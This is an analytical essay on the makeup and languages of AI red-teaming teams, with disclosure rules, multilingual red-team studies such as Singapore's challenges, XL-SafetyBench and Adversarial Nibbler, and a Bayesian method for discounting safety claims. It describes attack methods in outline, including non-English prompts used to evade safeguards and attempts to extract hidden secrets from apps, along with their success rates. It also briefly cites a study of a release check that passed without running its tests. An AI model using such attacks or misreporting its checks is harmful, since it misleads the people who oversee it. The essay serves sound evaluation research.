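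Google has collected more information in its research. For *STAR*, a research paper like Anthropic's in 2022, its DeepMind researchers asked participants about their demographic backgrounds and used the answers in the study's design. Feffer and colleagues found that developers in their six cases usually disclosed the cost of red teaming if they had used crowdworkers, but not if they had used experts. Companies seem more inclined to treat crowdworkers as study participants, whose pay and characteristics belong in the write-up, and experts as advisers.

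#### Meta's 350 red teamers

When Meta released Llama 2, it described its red teamers in more detail than most developers do. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Llama 2* that more than 350 employees, contractors and people from outside firms had taken part in red teaming. They listed specialities ranging from election fraud and civil rights to creative writing. They also said the group included people of various ethnicities, genders and economic backgrounds, but they gave no figures, so there could have been as few as one person from each background.

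Meta was clearer about which languages its red teamers tested than OpenAI had been for GPT-4. They focused on answers in English, but wrote some of their prompts in other languages because this is a known way to get around safeguards. Readers could therefore see that Meta had barely examined the model's answers in other languages, such as Indonesian.

Meta also reported that successful attacks per tester fell from 1.8 an hour to 0.45 over several rounds, as it improved the smallest version of Llama 2. The model probably became safer, but the rate would also fall if the same testers ran out of ideas, and a new group with different backgrounds might have raised it again.

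Meta wrote in 2024 that its red team for Llama 3 included multilingual specialists who knew about harmful content in particular geographic markets. That knowledge is closer to what a tester needs to recognize a local insult than nationality or certified language skills are. Meta didn't disclose how many of these specialists it had or which markets they knew. It used a similar description for Llama 4 in 2025.

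#### DeepSeek's 50 languages

The Chinese developer DeepSeek tested far more languages than Anthropic. The supplement to its 2025 *Nature* paper on the model R1 describes a set of 9,330 safety questions in 50 languages. DeepSeek produced the set by translating existing questions with language models and having people correct the results. It didn't describe these people, so readers can't tell how many of the 50 languages they spoke.

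Translation is a reasonable way to test whether safeguards that work in Chinese and English also work in Dutch or Swahili, but a poor way to find harms that exist only in Dutch or Swahili. For example, a translated question about bullying is unlikely to include the Dutch insult *pannenkoek*, even if someone carefully corrects the grammar.

| Document | What it reports about people | Languages |
|---|---|---|
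| Anthropic's 2022 paper | 324 US crowdworkers, with a survey of 115 | No figures |
| Llama 2 (2023) | More than 350 people; specialities listed; demographic variety without figures | Mostly answers in English, with some prompts in other languages |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Areas of expertise, including knowledge of particular markets | "Multilingual" specialists |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | People corrected translations; no description of them | 50, mostly through translation |
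| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | Qualifications of participants in biology tests; mostly organizations for cybersecurity | Seven for harmful requests |

Anthropic's 2022 paper has the best information about who the testers were, and DeepSeek's has the longest list of languages. No document in the table reports how many people tested in each language.

### What the rules require

The main rules on AI testing in California and the EU do much more to require developers to disclose that outsiders took part than to require them to describe those outsiders.

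#### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer could probably comply by writing that two outside firms had tested the model for cyber and biological risks before release. That sentence would give a reader almost nothing to enter in the six composition fields.

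The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. This requirement therefore would not cover outsiders who tested for harassment in Yoruba. Developers may also redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

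#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document their adversarial testing, including any by outsiders. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one voluntary way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator. They must give the EU's AI Office any available reports from these evaluators or, if they used no independent evaluators, explain why.

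The Code comes closer than California's law to addressing who the testers are, because it calls for evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the relevant risk. This requirement covers only expertise, so a team of Americans with doctorates could meet it. Reports go first to the AI Office, and companies have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a regulator may know much more about the testers than the public does.

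Anthropic says in its Fable 5.1 card that it follows both the California law and the EU Code. It also named its testers and reported their hours, neither of which the California law requires.

#### Voluntary guidance

NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) is the clearest of these documents on why testers' backgrounds matter. It links the quality of red teaming to the team's background and expertise, and recommends demographically varied teams that understand the culture in which people will use the system. It also suggests involving people representative of the population concerned. A company could follow all of this advice without publishing anything about its testers.

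The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, pressures companies to publish. Its 2023 and 2024 editions gave companies credit for disclosing whether third parties had evaluated a model's risks and where in the world their data workers were. Anthropic's crowdworkers from 2022 would arguably count as data workers, because Anthropic used their choices to train its models. An expert who only tested a finished model would not, so a company could not earn a point for disclosing where such experts lived.

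| Rule or standard | Must companies follow it? | Outside involvement | Description of testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if they are large frontier developers | Publish its extent | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice | Only if they sign | Report to the AI Office | Expertise, but not countries or languages |
| NIST's profile | No | Recommended | Recommends variety, without publication |
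| Transparency Index, 2023–24 | No | Credit for disclosure | Location of data workers only |

Companies that disclose their testers' countries or languages therefore mostly do so by choice, which helps explain why the information appears in some cards but not others.

### Privacy, safety and security clearance

Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything they know about their testers. Someone who has tested a model's knowledge of nerve agents may not want strangers to find out. A person who wrote mock propaganda about an authoritarian government could be in danger if they or their family live there. These are strong arguments against publishing individual profiles but weaker ones against publishing totals, which can still identify people if compiled carelessly.

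#### Small groups

Suppose a developer hires 12 biosecurity experts: nine in the US, two in the UK and one in Singapore. Singapore has few such experts, so anyone in the field could probably guess who that person is. Omitting Singapore from the published breakdown doesn't help if the developer still publishes the total, because readers can see that one expert is missing and may guess the country from other clues.

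The company could instead report nine testers in the US and three elsewhere. This would still show that three-quarters of the team worked in one country, the most important fact about its geography. The company could also add the effective number of countries, which is 1.7 for this team.

Changes between releases can also identify someone. If one card lists 12 testers with none in Kenya, and the next lists 13 with one in Kenya, people may well work out who the new recruit is. Setting a minimum group size, such as five, and merging smaller groups would mostly prevent this. Statistical agencies have long used similar methods for census tables.

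Reporting characteristics in combination is more likely to identify people than listing them separately. Anthropic's 2022 table had several rows with only one person, including one for Hispanic workers and one for non-binary workers. But it didn't show whether any of those rows described the same person, and the respondents were anonymous members of a group of 324. The same table would reveal much more about the 20 people OpenAI thanked by name in its Sora card, so a developer that publishes names should be more careful with sensitive totals.

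Publishing names with testers' consent also weakens a developer's privacy argument for leaving out countries. Anyone can easily look up a named professor's university, but a rough regional count, such as 14 testers in Europe, doesn't identify anyone.

#### Testers in danger

Merging small groups can hide details that readers need. If a team has only one Belarusian speaker, listing that person under "other languages" protects them but also hides whether anyone tested in Belarusian.

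Here the developer could count conversations instead of people. An entry of 340 conversations in Belarusian wouldn't show how many testers held them, or whether those testers lived in Minsk or Chicago. For a very sensitive subject, such as criticism of a particular government, the developer could give one total for all subjects in that language.

#### Security clearance

Some red teaming, especially on nuclear weapons risks, needs people with a government security clearance. Their employers may forbid them to disclose their role, and a list of their specialities could reveal what a government is worried about. Even the number of testers on these teams might be too sensitive to publish.

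But the rule for choosing these testers usually isn't secret. The US, for example, grants security clearances almost entirely to its own citizens. If a developer wrote that all its nuclear testers needed a US clearance, readers would know that nearly all of them were American, and why, without learning anything about any individual tester. Such secrecy applies only to a small part of the testing, and is no reason to withhold the languages in which other people tested for harassment or medical misinformation.

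#### Contractors and consent

Publishing the backgrounds of red teamers from outside firms can also reveal who they are. If a firm has eight employees and lists them on its website, readers could probably use a breakdown by country to identify individuals. A developer that uses several firms can reduce this risk by asking each for its figures and publishing only the combined total.

Developers also need consent to collect some of this information. European data protection law puts special limits on recording sensitive details such as ethnicity and sexual orientation. A voluntary survey is the obvious method, but Anthropic's experience suggests most people may not answer.

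Developers can usually count red teamers by country and language without a survey, because a company or its contractor normally knows which country it is paying someone in, and software can identify the language of a conversation. They could therefore publish both counts for nearly everyone on the team, and report ethnicity, if at all, only for those who choose to answer.

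## What tests by people in other countries and languages have found

OpenAI thought its choice of GPT-4 testers had probably influenced which risks they looked for and how they judged them, but it didn't measure either effect. Governments and researchers have since run tests with people from Asia, Africa and elsewhere, who found harms that an English-speaking team would probably have missed. But models often behaved only slightly worse in other languages than in English, and sometimes better.

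Such tests often don't separate three possible causes of a failure. Suppose a Dutch tester reports that a chatbot wrote a rhyme calling someone a *pannenkoek*, which means "pancake" but is also a mild insult. The chatbot's Dutch may be too weak to identify the insult. Its Dutch may be good enough, but its safeguards may work better in English. Or it may write mild insults in any language, and this one was found only because the tester spoke Dutch. Only the third cause is strictly about the tester's background, but a team that writes every prompt in English is unlikely to discover the other two either.

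### Singapore's first challenge

In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organized a search for cultural stereotypes in Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Aya 23 and Singapore's SEA-LION. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) counts it among three of the largest public red-teaming exercises run by third parties. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

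According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 specialists in subjects such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine countries: China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Japan sent six people (University of Tokyo, 2024), so each country's results probably depend on about half a dozen testers. The testers wrote to the models as ordinary users would, in English and in a language of their own country. They flagged 2,209 answers, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them as biased. Of these, 86.1% had taken only one prompt.

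Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted failures and English for 30.6%. These shares don't show whether the models failed more often in regional languages, because that also depends on the number of attempts in each language. If testers had written 7,000 prompts in regional languages and 3,000 in English, a model that failed equally often in both would have produced almost the same split. IMDA acknowledges that the testers' command of each language also affected the result.

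The testers' priorities are better evidence of what a Western team might overlook. The organizers started from BBQ, a widely used bias test with nine categories relevant to English speakers in the US. Before the challenge, each country's team chose the three kinds of bias that concerned it most. India's team put caste first, and five of the nine teams chose prejudice against people from particular regions of their country. BBQ has no category for either. Vietnamese testers also wanted to look for bias against the young, because older people receive more respect in Vietnam.

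But much of what the testers found would have been familiar to an American. Gender bias made up the largest share of accepted failures, at 26.1%, and most of the examples testers had raised beforehand were conventional, such as the idea that women should look after the home while men earn the money.

### The same testers in two languages

IMDA's second challenge, in January 2026, was much better designed for comparing languages. Its *Challenge Report* (2026) describes how more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to make simulated apps reveal hidden information. They had the same seven tasks in English and in a regional language, such as Khmer, Lao or Burmese. The apps ran on two fairly small models from 2025, Google's Gemma 3 and a new version of SEA-LION.

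The same people tested in both languages, so differences between testers can't explain the results. The testers also didn't have to recognize a cultural harm, because each app either revealed a secret code or didn't. This almost completely rules out the third cause.

IMDA sorted the attempts into four types of attack and calculated how often each type succeeded. The first type succeeded 22% of the time in English and 53% in regional languages, and the second 48% and 59%. The third worked about equally well in both (46% and 47%), and the fourth worked better in English (38%, against 26%). Protection was usually weaker in regional languages, but an English-speaking tester would also have found many successful attacks.

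These rates count attempts, so a persistent tester affects them more than one who gives up early. If people did the English tasks first, practice may have helped them with the second set. The regional figures are also averages across countries, which can hide large differences. For example, Vietnamese testers finished their easy tasks within 30 minutes, but their approach worked less well on apps in other languages, such as Malay, so a developer that tests in Vietnamese can't assume it has covered Malay.

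The design also doesn't separate the first two causes. An app that reveals a secret in Khmer may have misinterpreted the instruction to keep it, or it may have interpreted the instruction correctly but failed to detect an attempt to get around it.

### The government institutes' joint tests

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, and a network of these institutes runs joint exercises. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first, a trial on a single model. The next covered ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Its results first appeared in February 2025, in Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

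*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. Singapore led the work, with staff from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The team tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both from 2024, with over 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions. People who knew each language then rated the answers.

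On average, raters found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but their results all stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English ones. The choice of model could matter more than the language. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of harm.

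#### Results that went the other way

English had a lower acceptability rate on privacy than other languages, about 8 points below the best of them for one model and about 14 points below for the other. An English-speaking team was therefore well placed to find one of the larger problems.

Raters found no significant gap in acceptability between the models' answers to English prompts and to the same prompts in Cantonese. Cases where only the answer to the English prompt was acceptable were about as common as the reverse. But the models rarely answered the Cantonese prompts in Cantonese. One model answered half of them entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin, so the test gives little information about how safe a model's answers in Cantonese would be.

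The Farsi rater found 21 cases out of 496, or about 4%, in which only the English answer was acceptable. The rater also accepted some weaker answers. For example, when a prompt suggested denying girls an education, the English answer condemned the idea strongly and the Farsi answer disagreed only mildly, but the rater accepted both. One person rated all the Farsi answers, so another Farsi speaker might have judged some of them differently.

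#### What the raters contributed

Vij and colleagues also looked at why ratings differed between English and the other languages. In over 80% of cases, the gap came from differences in the content of the answers, not from a rater's subjective judgement. This suggests that the third cause explains only a small part of the difference in this test. However, the finding doesn't distinguish poor comprehension from weak safeguards. One model passed a French test because it misread the question it was supposed to leave unanswered.

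Local knowledge still affected some ratings. The Cantonese prompts used the Hong Kong dialect, but the rater applied Canadian law. One prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright in Canada, so the rater considered it an invalid test of whether the model would help someone infringe copyright.

The institutes also had a language model grade the answers, and its grades differed from the human raters' on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu answers. It often passed answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In Farsi, it failed to flag advice to share secret defence information through messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers. Developers that automate their grading could therefore lose some of the benefit of a more varied team.

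#### Who chose the questions

People in the group don't necessarily have much influence over the search. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a paper on AI evaluation in Africa, points out that Kenyan staff rated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the section on them, but didn't choose the models or define the measures. The institutes had translated the prompts from existing tests, so the Kenyans could improve the wording but had little chance to add harms missing from the original lists.

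They had slightly more influence on the network's third exercise, which tested AI agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in English and eight other languages. Kenya contributed 10 new fraud tasks out of a total of 158 tasks, according to Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. The other 148 came from published datasets.

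### Newer models in ten countries

The best comparison of more recent models is *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026). It tested 10 leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 27 models developed for particular countries. It used separate tests for the US, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Language models drafted the tests, and two native speakers for each country, who had each lived there for at least 15 years, made the final selection.

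For each country, the first part has 450 disguised requests for harmful help. Half of the topics are specific to the country, such as fraud involving *jeonse*, the large deposits that many South Korean tenants pay. The table shows how often two of the models gave an unsafe answer.

| Country | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | 33.8% | 30.9% |
| Germany | 36.2% | 43.3% |
| US | 40.4% | 30.4% |
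| South Korea | 45.3% | 61.8% |
| Japan | 58.0% | 38.9% |
| UAE | 63.8% | 78.4% |

Both models did worst on the UAE's requests. GPT-5.4 gave fewer unsafe answers for Türkiye and Germany than for the US. The ranking of countries also differs between models, so a developer can't rely on a competitor's results to decide which languages need the most attention.

These percentages are much higher than ordinary users would see, because Choi and colleagues kept only requests that had already succeeded against other models in development. Small differences between countries also mean little, because GPT-5.2 graded the answers and agreed with human graders about 83% of the time.

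Each country had its own requests in its own language, so the UAE's high rates could come from weaker safeguards in Arabic or from requests that would be harder to refuse in any language. Giving the models the same requests in English would help distinguish these explanations.

The second part tests whether models detect a cultural problem that nobody has pointed out. For example, someone might ask for help with a thank-you gift in France and mention chrysanthemums, which the French associate with death. Choi and colleagues found that models good at resisting harmful requests weren't always good at detecting such problems. A developer that publishes only a refusal rate therefore doesn't report this kind of failure.

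### Adversarial Nibbler

The studies so far mostly compare languages. Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest to find harmful pictures from image generators, offers better evidence about who recognizes a harm. Participants wrote innocent-looking prompts, picked out any harmful images that resulted and labelled the type of harm.

The first round of Adversarial Nibbler ran from July to October 2023 and used DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024). Of the 214 people who tried it, 88 submitted images. Website visits suggest that about 57.5% of participants were in North America, 21% in Asia and 13% in Europe, with almost none in Africa. The organizers aimed their publicity mainly at academics, so the group probably resembled OpenAI's early red teams in geography and education.

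Five professional safety raters then checked each image. They largely agreed with the participants about sexual content. Participants labelled 821 images as sexually explicit, and at least three raters gave that label to 769. Participants labelled 407 images as containing stereotypes or bias, but at least three raters agreed on only three of those images.

Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds and experiences strongly influence what they see as a stereotype. The participants may also have been too quick to apply the label, or the raters' training may have taught them to apply it narrowly. The comparison doesn't establish which group was right, but it shows how a developer could recruit testers for their local knowledge and then lose most of their findings if staff without that knowledge had to confirm every report.

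#### The second round in Africa

Google's researchers noticed the lack of African participants and ran the next round mainly in sub-Saharan Africa, from October 2023 to January 2024. Aroyo and Smith-Loud (2024) reported in *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* that 83 of the 111 participants came from 14 countries in the region. Some of them objected to a picture of a cat's eye because it could frighten people who associate cats with witchcraft, a problem that a tester in the United States would probably have missed.

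Although most participants were African, only 127 of the 3,716 prompts, or about 3%, used African languages. Testers don't necessarily test in the languages they speak, which also applies to the 45 languages in the GPT-4o card. Aroyo and Smith-Loud's account shows that the new group found different things, but it gives no failure rates for the two rounds, so it doesn't show whether the models failed more often.

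#### Students in Ghana, Nigeria and India

In a later, larger study, *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. At least 524 students submitted 26,139 harmful images through an interface much like Adversarial Nibbler's. The image generators, including Imagen 2 and older versions of Stable Diffusion, were no longer new, so the study is more useful for comparing testers than for judging current models.

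Two of its examples show different ways in which local knowledge helps. A participant in Ghana asked for an Ewe surgeon (a member of the Ewe people) performing heart surgery and got a white man operating on a sheep. The mistake is obvious, but few people outside West Africa would have thought of the prompt. Another participant asked for an African man waving and objected that the man waved with his left hand, which people there frown upon. Anyone might have written that prompt, but the problem, like the non-native accents that red teamers heard in GPT-4o, is obvious only to someone who knows what to expect.

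Other participants reported a handshake where an Indian child should have touched an elder's feet, Diwali pictures that showed a different festival, and a broken mirror, which they considered a bad omen. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how a model should respond in such cases. Few people would want an image generator to refuse to draw a broken mirror, so developers need not block everything that draws a local objection.

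Only 83 prompts appeared in both this collection and Adversarial Nibbler's. This is weak evidence that the two groups looked for different things, because two people worried about the same harm would rarely choose exactly the same words. When the researchers grouped prompts by meaning, both collections included many about violence and sexually explicit scenes. Much of Adversarial Nibbler's remaining material came from one prolific participant, so some of the difference reflects that person's interests.

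Unexpectedly, a larger share of Adversarial Nibbler's prompts mentioned something specific to a culture (74%, compared with 58% of the students' prompts). The students' references covered a wider range, including food, rituals and local law, while Adversarial Nibbler's leaned towards art. Adversarial Nibbler's mostly Western participants had already found some religious and cultural harms, such as models showing Muslims drinking alcohol and depicting African landmarks poorly, but they were less likely to know about the left-handed wave.

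The guidance the students received also influenced the comparison. The organizers held workshops, encouraged the students to use local symbols, and gave regular feedback on which prompts were original. Students in Ohio with the same guidance might have produced more varied prompts too.

### Designs that can separate the causes

No single study here isolates all three causes, but each design removes some of the confusion.

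| Design | Example | What it helps to rule out | What remains mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people do the same tasks in two languages, with an objective result | Singapore, 2026 | Differences in who recognizes a harm | Comprehension and safeguards |
| Same prompts in several languages, with reasons for each difference in rating | Joint test of ten languages | Raters' subjective judgement | Comprehension and safeguards |
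| Separate count of irrelevant or incoherent answers | *XL-SafetyBench* | Poor comprehension that looks like safety | Language and country |
| Two groups rate the same images | Adversarial Nibbler, first round | Differences in the model's behaviour | Raters' culture and training |
| New testers write their own prompts | Ghana, Nigeria and India | Differences in interface | Background, instructions and choice of prompts |

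Counting incoherent answers matters because they can make a model seem safer than it is. Choi and colleagues found that, among the 27 models for particular countries, those that gave fewer unsafe answers tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent ones, with a correlation of −0.81. Part of that correlation arises because the same answer can't be counted in both groups. But a model that answers a request for help with fraud with nonsense hasn't refused, and it might help once its command of the language improves.

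Seah and colleagues took a similar approach in the third joint test. Raters decided whether an agent had behaved safely, and also recorded whether its answers were comprehensible, whether it had invented anything, and whether its actions matched its reasoning. But the raters could see two language models' verdicts while they worked, which may have influenced their own.

For the pancake rhyme, a developer could separate the causes by first asking the chatbot what it means to call someone a *pannenkoek*. If the answer mentions only breakfast, the problem is probably the model's Dutch. If the chatbot explains the insult correctly, the developer could ask it to call Daan a silly fool in English and a *pannenkoek* in Dutch. A refusal only in English would point to the safeguards. The developer could also show the Dutch rhyme, with a literal translation, to people from Utrecht and Ohio and compare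 their ratings to see how much recognition depends on background.

### Specialists, students and ordinary users

Most studies that recruited people from more countries still relied on people with academic backgrounds. Singapore's first in-person challenge used specialists, and every participant in the study of Ghana, Nigeria and India was a university student. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that their students were younger, better educated and probably more familiar with Western media than most people in their regions. The native speakers who selected the tests for *XL-SafetyBench* all had at least a bachelor's degree. These studies therefore can't show how objections differ between, for example, a farmer and an engineering student in Punjab, who may object to quite different pictures.

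Singapore's first challenge allows a rough comparison between specialists and online participants. After the specialists had finished, 308 people from seven countries took part online. They flagged 3,104 answers as biased, and annotators accepted 1,887 of these reports, or 60.8%. The acceptance rate for the specialists' reports was almost the same, at 60.4%.

This null result is useful but limited, because two groups can be right equally often and still find different failures, and the online participants may have included many academics. The specialists found more per person, about 25 accepted failures each compared with six, but they had travelled to Singapore for an organized event, while online participants could log in for as little time as they liked over 12 days.

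The testers in the 2026 challenge included linguists and sociologists as well as cybersecurity and AI specialists. IMDA reports that, after some technical training, all of them completed at least one task in English and one in a regional language. People without a technical career could evidently find some leaks. Only six testers completed all the tasks in both languages, and knowing their professions would help show whether technical skill mattered more for the harder tasks.

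In *STAR*, red teamers and ordinary users reported very different problems, but they also had different aims. A fairer test of specialists and ordinary users would give both groups the same model, instructions, pay and hours, and recruit them from the same place. IMDA's second challenge already controls most of these conditions when comparing languages. To compare occupations, IMDA could invite 40 linguists and 40 bus drivers from Jakarta and have the same annotators check what they find.

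## How to discount a claim of coverage

A discount is the reduction in confidence that a reader applies to a coverage claim because of who did the testing. Readers seldom have enough information to calculate it exactly, but they can avoid letting heavy testing in one language count as testing in every language. The procedure has four steps:

1. Identify exactly what the developer claims.
2. List the users or languages that the claim extends to.
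3. Find out how much of the testing reached each group.
4. Lower confidence for each group separately.

The exact wording of a claim matters because a modest result can easily be restated as a bigger one. *Silent Success* (2026) describes nine cases in which a claim was stronger than its evidence, including a release check that passed without running its tests. In seven of them, a single query, command or comparison would have exposed the mistake. For a system card, the useful comparison is between the people the claim covers and the people in the tests. Changing "Our testers found no harassment" to "The model doesn't harass users" extends the claim from some conversations to all users, including Dutch schoolchildren, for whom tests in English are weak evidence.

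A list of languages doesn't show how much testing each group received. Software engineers have a similar problem when they measure how much of a program their tests run. *Silent Success* cites a study of 31,000 sets of tests for five Java systems, in which this measure had only a low to moderate correlation with finding faults after controlling for the number of tests. A red team could likewise test in 45 languages and find very little in most of them. The effective number of countries shows how concentrated a team was, but not how many tests it ran in a given language, such as Dutch.

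A reported failure doesn't need to be discounted because of who found it. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI printed the model's replies to someone who wanted to post "I hate Jews" without Twitter removing it. Even the release version answered by expressing "dislike towards a certain group of people who follow Judaism". That is a failure wherever the tester came from. A report that testers found no failure does need a discount, and a simple probability calculation shows how large it can be.

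### A simple model

Suppose a model either has a certain flaw or doesn't. Let q be the probability that a reader gives to the flaw before seeing any results, and p the probability that one test would reveal the flaw if it exists. If the tests are independent, all n of them miss an existing flaw with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the flaw exists even though nobody found it:

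probability after no finding = q(1 − p)ⁿ / [q(1 − p)ⁿ + 1 − q]

The numerator is the chance that the flaw exists and every test missed it. The denominator adds to that the chance that the flaw doesn't exist. The formula assumes that testers never report a flaw that isn't there.

In this illustration, which doesn't use measurements of any model, a flaw has a 30% chance of existing (q = 0.3), and each test has a 5% chance of finding it if it exists (p = 0.05). If a red team runs 80 tests in English, the chance that all of them miss an existing flaw is about 1.7%, so a clean result lowers the probability of the flaw from 30% to about 0.7%. If the team runs only two tests in Dutch, the chance that both miss is about 90%, so a clean result lowers the probability only to about 28%.

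A reader who pooled the results would count 82 clean tests and put the risk at 0.6% for everyone, which would be too low for Dutch speakers by a factor of more than 40. Confidence that the flaw is absent should be about 99% in English and 72% in Dutch, so the discount for Dutch is roughly 27 percentage points.

| Independent tests with no finding | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
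| 2 | 27.9% | 29.6% | 30% |
| 10 | 20.4% | 27.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.3% | 26.0% | 30% |
| 40 | 5.2% | 22.3% | 30% |
| 80 | 0.7% | 16.1% | 30% |

English results are still relevant to Dutch, even when the languages are treated separately. Models often behave only slightly worse in other languages, so a clean result in English is some reason to expect a Dutch request for bomb-making instructions to fail too. The reader can allow for this by starting with a lower q for Dutch. With q = 0.1, two clean tests leave about 9%. But English tests give hardly any reason to lower q for an insult like *pannenkoek*, because no English test resembles it.

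Readers who don't want to choose a q can instead put an upper limit on how often the model fails. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a rule from medical statistics to AI testing: if n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. The exact limit is 3.7% for 80 tests and 78% for two. These limits apply only to the kinds of prompt the testers used.

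Finding rare failures takes far more tests. Kaur calculates that if a model fails on one prompt in 1,000, a test with 520 prompts will find nothing 59% of the time. Missing a clumsy joke wouldn't matter much, but missing instructions that help someone spread a disease could matter a great deal.

### Tests that repeat each other

The formula counts each test in full, but testers often write several versions of one idea. If a prompt fails to expose a flaw, a reworded version will probably fail too.

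Survey statisticians correct for this repetition by calculating an effective sample size. Kaur uses the formula n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is how strongly results within a family are correlated, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. Suppose the 80 English tests come in families of ten. If ρ = 0.1, they are equivalent to about 42 independent tests, and the probability of the flaw after a clean result is about 4.7%, compared with 0.7% for 80 independent tests. If ρ = 1, they are equivalent to only eight, and the probability is 22%. Using the effective sample size to calculate the probability is an approximation, but it is much better than ignoring the repetition.

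Engineers who certify safety equipment have the same concern. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) studied the example of software that protects a nuclear power plant. They concluded that assuming that tests are statistically independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic when the tests find no failures.

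When an expert adjusts each prompt in response to the last answer, Kaur counts the whole session as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. One skilled session can have a much higher chance of finding the flaw than a single prompt does, but treating it as a hundred independent tests would still overstate the evidence.

### Testers who don't recognize the harm

A test reveals a flaw only if the prompt triggers the bad answer and the tester recognizes it, so p is the product of those two chances. If one prompt in ten would produce the insult and testers notice half of the insults they see, p is 0.05.

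If no tester recognizes the insult, p is zero and (1 − p)ⁿ is 1 for any number of tests, so the probability stays at 30%, as in the last column of the table. A tester from Ohio who knows *pannenkoek* only as the Dutch word for "pancake" could make the chatbot call Daan one 80 times and report every reply as harmless.

A reader usually doesn't know whether anyone on the team would recognize the harm. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that nobody would, and otherwise p is 0.05. Eighty clean tests then leave the probability of the flaw at about 8.4%, and even a million would lower it only to 7.9%. Beyond a certain point, adding one tester who knows the language helps more than any number of extra tests by people who don't.

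*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) discusses the same difficulty for ordinary software. When every test passes, the inputs may all have been easy, or the method for judging failures may have missed real ones. An assessor needs other evidence to rule out these explanations. A few failures can help, because they prove that the tests weren't all bound to pass. If a developer reports that its testers found three insults in Dutch, its claim that they found no others is more believable than a claim that they found none at all.

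A developer can also check its testers directly. Kaur recommends measuring how often a test detects a dangerous ability by trying the test on a model already known to have it. A developer could similarly slip 20 Dutch insults, confirmed by native speakers, into the answers its graders review. If the graders flag ten, they recognize about half. If they flag none, the developer should stop counting their clean results as evidence.

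### Hate speech across languages

For a claim that a model refuses to write hate speech in every language it supports, the relevant groups are speakers of each language, and probably people in different regions, since a word can be a slur in one country and harmless in another.

Anthropic's overall score for Claude Fable 5.1 combines results from 16 policy areas and seven languages, or 112 combinations of topic and language. The score was about 95% without the app's added instructions and 99.53% with them. The model scored lower than its predecessor, which Anthropic attributed mostly to requests about illegal substances and, to a lesser extent, disordered eating and targeted violence. Anthropic didn't say which languages contributed most or give a separate figure for hate speech alongside these results.

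None of the tests were in Dutch, which wasn't one of the seven languages. A reader in Utrecht therefore has little reason to change their earlier estimate, unless the tests in other languages offer some reassurance about Dutch.

Some tests were in Hindi, but a reader can't tell how many concerned hate speech. Suppose there were ten prompts for each combination, or 1,120 in all. If the model refused all ten Hindi prompts about hate speech, the illustrative 30% would fall only to about 20%. The large total makes the evidence for any one language look stronger than it is.

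In Anthropic's results, the graders marked about one answer in 20 as harmful in the version without the app's instructions, so the test could detect at least some harms. Anthropic also chose to grade strictly, and the graders flagged many answers that discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. Strict grading helps with that sort of problem, but it doesn't help a grader recognize a Hindi slur they have never come across.

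### Political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) makes several claims about ChatGPT that should be discounted by different amounts. OpenAI tested models with about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles. It took the topics from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues such as gender roles and parenting. It found that its GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than earlier models.

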